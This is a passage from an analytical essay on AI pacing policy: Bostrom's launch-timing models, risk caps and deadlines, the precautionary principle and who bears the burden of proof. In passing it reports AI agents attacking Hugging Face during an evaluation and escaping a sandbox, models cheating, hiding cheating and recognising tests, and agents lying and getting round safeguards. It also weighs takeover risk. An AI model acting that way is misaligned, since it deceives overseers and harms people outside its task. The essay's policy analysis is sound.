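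Suppose the regulator allows a million users and the firm stops at 200,000. The firm wants to expand more than the public does, so it would hold back only if it had learned something worrying or expected that it might. The public would then want it to hold back too. If the firm knows nothing extra and expands to the cap, the regulator gets the outcome it would have chosen. The regulator therefore never expects to do worse than if it controlled the technology itself using only its own information, and no other rule gives a stronger guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) arrived at a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments.

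The theorem doesn't determine how high the cap should be. A regulator with little information could set it badly, and a guarantee of doing no worse than that regulator alone would then be worth little. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. Writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also thought that a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause was, in hindsight, premature, because later systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up.

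Governments can keep their options open without slowing AI development. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. This approach works only if the need for regulation becomes clear while governments still have time to act.

### How long to wait for safer AI

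In Bostrom's simplest model of when to launch, safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch by a fixed percentage each year. Before a launch, 1 in 40 people die each year. A successful launch would lower that to 1 in 1,400.

Let m₀ and m₁ be those two death rates, P the risk of a failed launch at a given time, and r the rate at which that risk is falling. To maximise people's life expectancy, one should keep waiting as long as

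rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is how much of the launch risk another year would remove. The right side is roughly the chance that a person will die during that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. Bostrom's formula gives these delays for different starting risks:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
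| 2% | none | none | 28 years |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The middle column shows why both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research removes 2 per cent of a 50 per cent risk each year, a year's wait lowers the risk by only one percentage point, while about 2.5 per cent of people die. Half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, but the wait still loses more lives than it saves. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, the risk falls within 20 months to about 1 per cent, which is too little to justify waiting longer. The longest delays come in between, when progress is fast enough to justify waiting but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly.

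The early launches at the top of the table are still dangerous. With a 50 per cent starting risk and 2 per cent progress, the best choice in the table is to launch at once and accept the full risk, because each person stands to gain over a thousand years of life. Someone who cares 3 per cent less about each successive year should wait somewhat longer. With a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent progress, the delay rises from 9.4 to about 11 years.

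The answer changes much more on an impersonal view, where all that matters is whether humanity survives. The relevant downside of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and the starting risk and rate of progress are the same as before, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk of a failed launch is below 1 per cent.

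Waiting could also become less harmful on the person-affecting view. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that death rates from ageing will drop by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then lead to roughly as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now, so a long delay might be worthwhile.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop theories about the real one. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities in their research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then slower progress once the easiest problems are solved.

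He therefore favours a short pause after the system exists but before its full deployment. Suppose three months of research on the finished system would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. About 0.6 per cent of people would die during those months, which is small compared with the ten-point reduction in risk. If a later year of research cut the risk only from 5 to 4 per cent, 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, which is more than the one-point reduction. In many of the cases he considers, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

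Bostrom also finds that it can be worth reaching AGI sooner to begin this more productive research. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is a good strategy if developers do stop before deployment. If they hurry because they expect a pause and competition then prevents one, they will have given up the slower research for nothing.

His last model adds tests. The developer doesn't know how risky the finished system is and considers seven possibilities equally likely, from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with an 80 per cent risk fails 80 per cent of the time. If one ignores the safety work between tests, passing one test lowers the developer's estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent, and passing a second lowers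 it to 12 per cent.

The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. On average, this does better than any launch date fixed in advance. But the calculation assumes that each test provides new evidence, which wouldn't be true if the system could recognise tests.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, development may resume at a much more dangerous speed. A pause might also never end. If leaders are always healthy enough to expect several more decades of life, each generation of them may have its own reasons to delay the launch.

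### The danger of standing still

In Bostrom's models, AI can kill everyone only at launch. But an advanced system might be dangerous before then, in which case a pause prolongs the danger. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger of being in a certain situation, such as operating a powerful but unreliable model, and it builds up as long as the situation lasts. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

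Suppose a stage of AI development carries a state hazard of 1 per cent a month. Passing through it in six months carries a risk of about 6 per cent, and taking a year raises this to about 11 per cent. Suppose also that the step to the next stage carries a 5 per cent risk however long people take over it. A delay helps only if people use the time to make the technology safer, or if haste adds to the danger.

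In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply this to technology in general. If the danger depends only on the level of technology, moving faster through a dangerous period lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. Stopping permanently at a level where the danger is constant, however small, makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. Moving faster increases step hazard, the risk from the advances themselves, only if the monthly danger rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger, going half as fast halves the total risk.

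Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged if governments regulate it optimally, because people have more reason to pay for safety as they become richer. But they also show that if safety measures arrive on a fixed timetable, faster progress can raise the risk, because dangerous technology may arrive before the measures needed to control it. Advocates of slowing AI down generally fear the second case, and American and Chinese AI policy in 2026 looks much closer to it than to optimal regulation.

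### A cap of 1 per cent a month

A regulator could limit the danger directly and let the pace of development adjust. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists such a risk cap as one of four options for the American government. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research, and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, perhaps nine months old. Under the risk cap, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month.

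The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap in principle because it rewards companies for slowing down only when that reduces the risk. A company could also comply by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. Like other risk thresholds, the cap relies on unreliable estimates, and companies will press for low ones.

Even if the estimates were accurate, 1 per cent a month would be a large risk. Over 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe from one company would be about 16.5 per cent (1 − 0.99^18). If three companies each used their full allowance, the combined chance would be about 42 per cent. A slower path under the same cap could carry more risk, because 30 months at 1 per cent comes to 26 per cent for each company.

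The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high and doubts that companies could do much better while competing with China. To illustrate, it supposes that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The safety regime might cut that chance to about 40 per cent. The project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

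### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that wants to limit the risk without losing its lead has to keep danger below a ceiling and meet a deadline for development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) examines whether it can do both. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models and safety research. Safety research reduces the danger from the current model and all later ones, but nobody knows by how much.

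Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. In his scenario, the hazard rate has a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and under the deadline no stage can arrive more than 12 months late, so the laboratory has at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 1 − e^(−2.82), or about 94 per cent. The hazard rate is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.84 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.94 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

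The required safety research fits within 30 months if it is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were less than 57 per cent as productive, 30 months of safety research alone would not be enough, and no rule could meet both conditions. The true threshold is somewhat higher than 57 per cent because the laboratory also has to develop the models.

He then describes a policy that would work even if safety research were only 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. For the first 12 months, the laboratory does only safety research. It then develops its models exactly as it would have done at full speed, but a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development takes an eighth of the laboratory's supply instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. At 69 per cent productivity, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 75 per cent in the scenario where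 the laboratory goes at full speed. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the risk is 2 per cent.

In exchange for this reduction in risk, customers would get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, a different version of the policy would reduce that loss to about 4 per cent, though it would leave an 8 per cent risk. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be valuable even before it made any model safer.

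These numbers depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which gave the 75 per cent, the 40 per cent and the 18 months as examples and stressed its uncertainty. Gan worked backwards from these figures, treating the fall from 75 to 40 per cent as the result of a one-year pause, to estimate that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured any such quantity. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that the danger ends when the final model is finished.

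The ceiling alone would allow a risk far above 8 per cent. A laboratory that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy's risk is far lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a limit on the total risk would control the probability of catastrophe directly.

Slowing down could make matters worse if safety research achieved nothing. In Gan's scenario, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models without learning anything useful.

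### An early pause or a late one

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, while Bostrom wants a pause near the end. They disagree partly about when research is most productive. If safety research became three times as productive during development, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applied by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario would move from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 per cent, while pausing immediately would lower it to 30 per cent.

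Bostrom and Gan also differ on whether an advanced system is dangerous before its launch. Bostrom treats a finished but undeployed system as posing no danger of its own, though he allows that the world may become more dangerous around that time. In Gan's scenario, merely keeping the model in operation accounts for half the danger at full speed. A pause with ordinary safety research stops being worthwhile about two months before the end, because by then each month with the existing model adds more risk than the research removes.

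A developer might avoid some of this danger by switching the model off during a pause, but then nobody could test it or use it for research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so testing a model before release can also cause harm. A late pause therefore makes sense only if researchers can contain the system while they study it.

### Whether the evidence would come in time

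Some people doubt that waiting would reveal what we most need to know. If MIRI is right that many of the problems don't appear in weaker systems, perhaps because they have no chance of taking over, waiting before the dangerous system exists would produce little useful evidence. Once it exists, the evidence may arrive at the same time as the catastrophe. On this view, the tests on weaker systems in the test example would catch well under 65 per cent of dangerous ones, so never launching would be better than testing and then launching.

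The usual reply is that researchers have already learned a good deal from weaker systems. They have seen models cheat, hide their cheating and recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI's agents have escaped from a sandbox. None of these systems could have taken over the world, and each gave developers a chance to study a problem before it could do irreparable harm.

This is good evidence that some serious problems appear early, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Studying a weaker system is also a better way to find a problem than to confirm that a solution will still work on a stronger one. Gan's results depend heavily on how much of what researchers learn at the start still applies later. If half of it stopped applying by the end, a year of safety research followed by normal development would no longer keep the danger below the ceiling, even at the productivity he assumes.

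Researchers could test how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. Before each new model is trained, they could predict from its predecessors how it will misbehave and which safeguards will hold, and publish the predictions. Over many models, the accuracy of these predictions would help researchers judge how much to trust evidence from weaker systems. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt about the first system capable of taking over, because no earlier system would have had a real opportunity to do so.

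Weaker systems are useful as a warning only if people have time to study them before stronger ones replace them. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI moves through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which contain three-quarters of the danger. Researchers would have only weeks to examine the models most like the final one. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come at this late stage, when the models would also be more useful as research assistants.

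## Who must prove what before governments act

In 1992 more than 170 governments adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under its Principle 15, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle, which people now also apply to AI.

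The principle concerns the burden of proof, which determines who must supply evidence and who wins if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove guilt, and the defendant goes free if the prosecutor fails. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the drug stays off the market if the trials are inconclusive. Evidence about superintelligence could stay inconclusive until somebody builds it, in which case the decision would depend on which side has the burden of proof.

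Governments also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they act. Suppose restricting a harmless technology would cause a loss of B, allowing a dangerous one would cause a loss of L, and the technology is dangerous with probability p. If the restriction would work, a government that wants the smaller expected loss should impose it when pL > (1 − p)B, which means p > B/(B + L). If the disaster is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, any chance of danger above 1 per cent is enough. A government that won't act until it is 90 per cent sure is treating a needless restriction as nine times as bad as the disaster. Few people would defend that comparison when the disaster is extinction, though they might doubt that the restriction would work or that anyone can estimate p.

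### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 is a weak form of the precautionary principle. It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but a government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or wouldn't work. Under the strong form, nobody may start an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, comes close to this by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

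The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation. A ban on nuclear power might lead people to burn more coal, and a ban on genetically modified crops might leave some people hungry. Nobody can prove such a ban safe, so the strong form rules it out along with the technology. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He accepted the weak form, as well as a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

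The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to repair the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying this rule to every decision would be absurd, since it would rule out even crossing a road. Gardiner would apply it only when people can't trust the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The outcomes also have to be realistic, so a merely imaginable catastrophe doesn't count.

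Daniel Steel proposes a different repair in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Anyone who applies the principle has to specify a precaution, how serious a harm must be to justify it, and how much evidence of that harm is needed. Steel requires the precaution to be consistent, meaning that it mustn't carry a risk that meets the same standards of harm and evidence. Among consistent precautions, one should choose the least costly.

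### A ban on superintelligence, and a rush to build it

The weak form gives little guidance about a ban. A supporter can argue that uncertainty about extinction is no excuse for delaying it. An opponent can accept this and reply that a ban isn't cost-effective, or that uncertainty about whether superintelligence would cure cancer is no excuse for delaying the cure.

The strong form forbids both launching a superintelligence and banning it, because nobody can show that either would be safe. A ban might leave development to a secret project or give governments powers they would abuse. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, claims that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The essay adds that a pause may be hard to reverse, since AI depends on a surge of investment that might not return. But it accepts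 that Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would continue without that investment, so a pause might delay AI for a long time without preventing it permanently.

For some people, Gardiner's conditions support a ban. On Bostrom's figures, launching gives each person 1,400 years or nothing, while a ban that holds gives them 40, so maximin favours the ban. A healthy person who is content with 40 years could accept this. Someone with a terminal illness cares a great deal about the possible gain, so Gardiner's rule doesn't apply to them. The rule also gives no reason to prefer a ban that could fail and end in extinction, since the worst outcome is the same with or without such a ban.

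Steel's consistency test is more discriminating, and it makes a stronger case against rushing to build superintelligence than for banning it. Suppose a government acts against any threat of extinction for which scientists can describe a plausible mechanism. If superintelligence is such a threat, a ban passes the test unless the ban itself could plausibly lead to extinction, such as through a war over enforcement or a pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped. If the government instead acts against any threat to millions of lives, a ban is harder to justify, because delaying cures for major diseases could also lead to millions of deaths. Rushing to build superintelligence to save those lives fails the test under either standard, as long as extinction by AI is plausible.

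Steel's test also favours the least burdensome measure that would be enough. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares, MIRI's president, wants to halt the training of general-purpose systems but keep narrower ones for purposes such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. If that removed the danger, the test would favour it over a ban on all advanced AI.

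Much still depends on how much evidence makes a danger plausible. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses the precautionary principle to argue for a duty of caution about artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that general intelligence may itself be a liability. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while our species has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival. Klotz doesn't want AI research to end, and this evidence would be far too weak to justify ending it, since humans are a single example and countless species without general intelligence have also died out.

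### Probabilities that nobody can check

Critics of precaution often doubt the probabilities behind it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that neither past events nor theory can justify a probability of extinction by AI. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough. Scientists can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine both methods to estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, extrapolating from thousands of small ones they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

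That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95 per cent sure that the first had the better Brier score, a common measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

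Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a partial remedy. In a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters predict smaller disasters as well as enormous ones, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check those forecasts, and small losses might reveal something about larger ones, as they do for asteroids. The comparison is much less reliable for AI, because the frauds and accidents behind small losses may have little in common with a takeover. (The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent.)

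Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such estimates, but not to companies or academics doing so. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this applies especially to costly rules that burden some people more than others, such as restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run.

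This is a good argument against justifying a law with a probability estimate alone, but it is less convincing as an argument for leaving companies free to build what they like. If a system might kill everyone, permitting it also imposes that risk on people who reasonably reject the developer's belief that it is safe. One reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim that restrictions would increase it. Unreliable probabilities are also one of the conditions under which Gardiner would apply maximin, so Narayanan and Kapoor may have strengthened the case for precaution.

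### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control. They argue that policymakers can't be sure of this and should therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

They favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Their examples include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a healthy free press. They call these "no regret" policies because such measures would help whatever happens with AI. They also want to encourage competition and open models, but accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore recommend it cautiously and want governments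 to be ready to change course.

They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls and bans on open models. The knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could expose everyone. They don't think a compromise would work, because policies that help contain a superintelligence can make ordinary abuses of power worse.

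Resilience can help people recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic, but not from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their view that such a disaster is unlikely, partly because they think AI's risks come mainly from deployment and organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, because nobody had yet deployed the agents involved.

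In a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers draw a different lesson from the same attack. They say they have no expertise in AI, and they have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. In their account, the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded it, and OpenAI had given them impossible tasks in a poorly secured sandbox with its usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, which is a fair comparison as long as the test environment can contain a failure.

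They call misalignment incoherent because people use the word both for a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and for one that breaks its instructions by hacking a website. These are two different problems, but a coherent concept can cover both, just as a lock can be faulty because it lets in a burglar or because it shuts out the owner.

Their criticism of p(doom) is more persuasive. In a 2025 study, RAND, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction through nuclear war because too few usable warheads exist, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. It found extinction through greenhouse gases plausible because AI might secretly produce very potent ones on a huge scale. The essay suggests that an AI able to take over that much industry could also make more warheads. It concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety,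 because a war that killed a billion people would be intolerable too. That is a good reason to work on lesser catastrophes, but it doesn't make extinction less likely. If RAND was wrong about the warheads, nuclear war may be another way extinction could happen.

### When waiting for evidence prevents people from finding it

Politicians have used the demand for evidence to stop legislation. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and said that AI rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand too much evidence before acting may never get it.

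Companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but published no report on what went wrong. American lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the document in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented harm has no past record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

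Casper and colleagues also point to industries that called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. Five of the 17 signatories to a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the document did not disclose.

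These examples show that a demand for evidence can serve the interests of the person making it, but they don't show that the demand is wrong, because they all come from disputes in which the alarm proved justified. A fair test would include false alarms, where the people who asked for more evidence were right. The tobacco case also differs from that of superintelligence. The evidence against tobacco was already strong in 1965, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, and some of the loudest warnings about it come from inside the AI industry.

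Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance of the risks may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce information. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine in full, and Britain only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

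Later that year Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. More recent proposals follow the same approach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Apollo Research wants the government to be told how far companies have automated AI research.

Supporters of such rules don't have to agree about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that seek evidence. The Indian Express opinion column *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* dismisses the numerical predictions but still calls for outsiders to be able to evaluate AI systems and for people to be able to stop them. The rules have drawbacks, and companies fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that any stricter laws would pass because the evidence persuaded lawmakers. But reporting alone won't stop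 a dangerous system, so someone has to act on the reports.

### If the disputes outlast the decision

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to act. Rules designed to produce evidence ease the dilemma, but they can't remove it if the decisive evidence arrives only with the disaster.

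Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks governments have to act now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) repeats his estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that superhuman AI kills everyone, but doesn't claim it is precise. He uses the figure to convey that researchers haven't settled several of the most basic disputes about AI. He doesn't expect them to do so before it is too late to change course. He believes what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

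The timing may be just as uncertain. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that nobody may know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for an international response. In that case, people would have to act while still uncertain or not act at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that Irving's 50 per cent is another number produced without a method. But his case for acting early doesn't depend on that figure. By the formula for B and L, a 5 per cent chance would be enough to justify acting early if extinction were more than 19 times as bad as a needless pause. His case does depend on a pause working and giving people time to resolve the disputes. If researchers still disagreed after ten years, Irving's reasoning would support extending the pause, and he would need another reason to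 end it.

### Cotra on speculation and science

Ajeya Cotra takes the risk of extinction seriously but has some sympathy with people who want to keep it out of legislation. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court. Judges exclude hearsay even when it is true, because admitting it would lead to too many wrongful convictions. Scientists likewise insist on peer review and reproducible experiments, which makes science slower than a perfect reasoner would be. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's rough estimate, scientists took another 80 years to reach a consensus.

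She thinks society should usually tolerate this slowness. She expects that relaxing policymakers' standards of evidence would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful rules for AI. Her position differs from Irving's because she worries about what other people would do if they too were allowed to act on speculation.

But she also thinks these standards have a serious chance of getting us killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. Her example comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In 2025 its researchers ran a randomised trial and found that AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When they tried to repeat the trial with later tools, their method stopped working before they could get a second result, because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having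 to do their usual tasks without AI.

Cotra still thinks scientists might agree in time. Researchers once argued about whether people would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and people now do all three. Thousands of public examples show agents lying, cheating or getting round safeguards. She doubts that the evidence will ever be as strong as it is for tobacco or climate change, but thinks it could become strong enough to support serious technical standards.

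She doesn't say how likely this is. She expects rapid progress to help, but it could also hurt, because a consensus about one generation of models may be out of date when the next arrives. Events have mostly settled questions about what companies would do and what AI can do. Whether a superintelligence would turn on people is harder to settle by observation. Her hope is most realistic for standards that respond to behaviour people have already seen.

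### How rules assign the burden

The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof entirely on developers, who would need both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support to have its proposed ban lifted. If scientists never agreed, a government that followed the Statement would keep the ban for ever, while one that waited for the consensus Cotra hopes for would never introduce new standards.

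Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. The polls suggest that most Americans would put the burden of proof on developers, but they don't show what evidence people would accept or what they would give up while waiting for it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that soon after the Statement appeared, the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

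AI companies have generally preferred conditional commitments, promising to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. This lets people who disagree about the future agree on what to do if a danger appears.

The wording of a safeguard rule matters when test results are unclear. Suppose that this happens for 40 models, 10 of which have a dangerous capability. A company that adds safeguards only when tests show the capability will leave those 10 without them, while a company that adds safeguards unless tests rule the capability out will also put them on 30 models that don't need them. Anthropic took the more cautious approach in May 2025, when it strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons.

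| Rule | Who has to supply evidence | What happens if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictive law without strong evidence of harm | Supporters of the law | Development continues |
| Safeguards if tests show a capability | The company's testers | The company adds no safeguards |
| Safeguards unless tests rule the capability out | The company | The company adds the safeguards |
| Process regulation | The company, whether or not anyone has shown a danger | The reporting continues |
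| Statement on Superintelligence | Whoever wants to build it | The prohibition stays |

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

A company can also withdraw a commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In a close race, it can now continue even if it fails to show that its safeguards are adequate, which would have required a pause under the old promise.

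There is a reasonable case for the change, since a cautious company that stops alone may just let less cautious ones take the lead. But if every leading company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when the race was closest and the pressure to cut corners was greatest.

Companies did pause some of their work later in 2026, after their own systems caused trouble. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

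That last condition puts the burden of proof on those claiming safety, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that burden. The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop without a law requiring it or proof of catastrophic danger. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop before an incident, or for years. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial on the calls for restraint from Altman and Dario Amodei, doubts that self-restraint will last, given the profit motive. It cites an estimate that major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds that year.

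Some American politicians want to take the decision away from the companies. Common Dreams reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and create a federal agency. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and Sanders renewed his call for a pause and a ban. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's own work or asked the government to intervene.

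The bill's pause would last until the government established federal safety regulations. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly officials wrote the rules, and they could finish before scientists agreed on whether the technology was safe.

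## How to weigh very small probabilities

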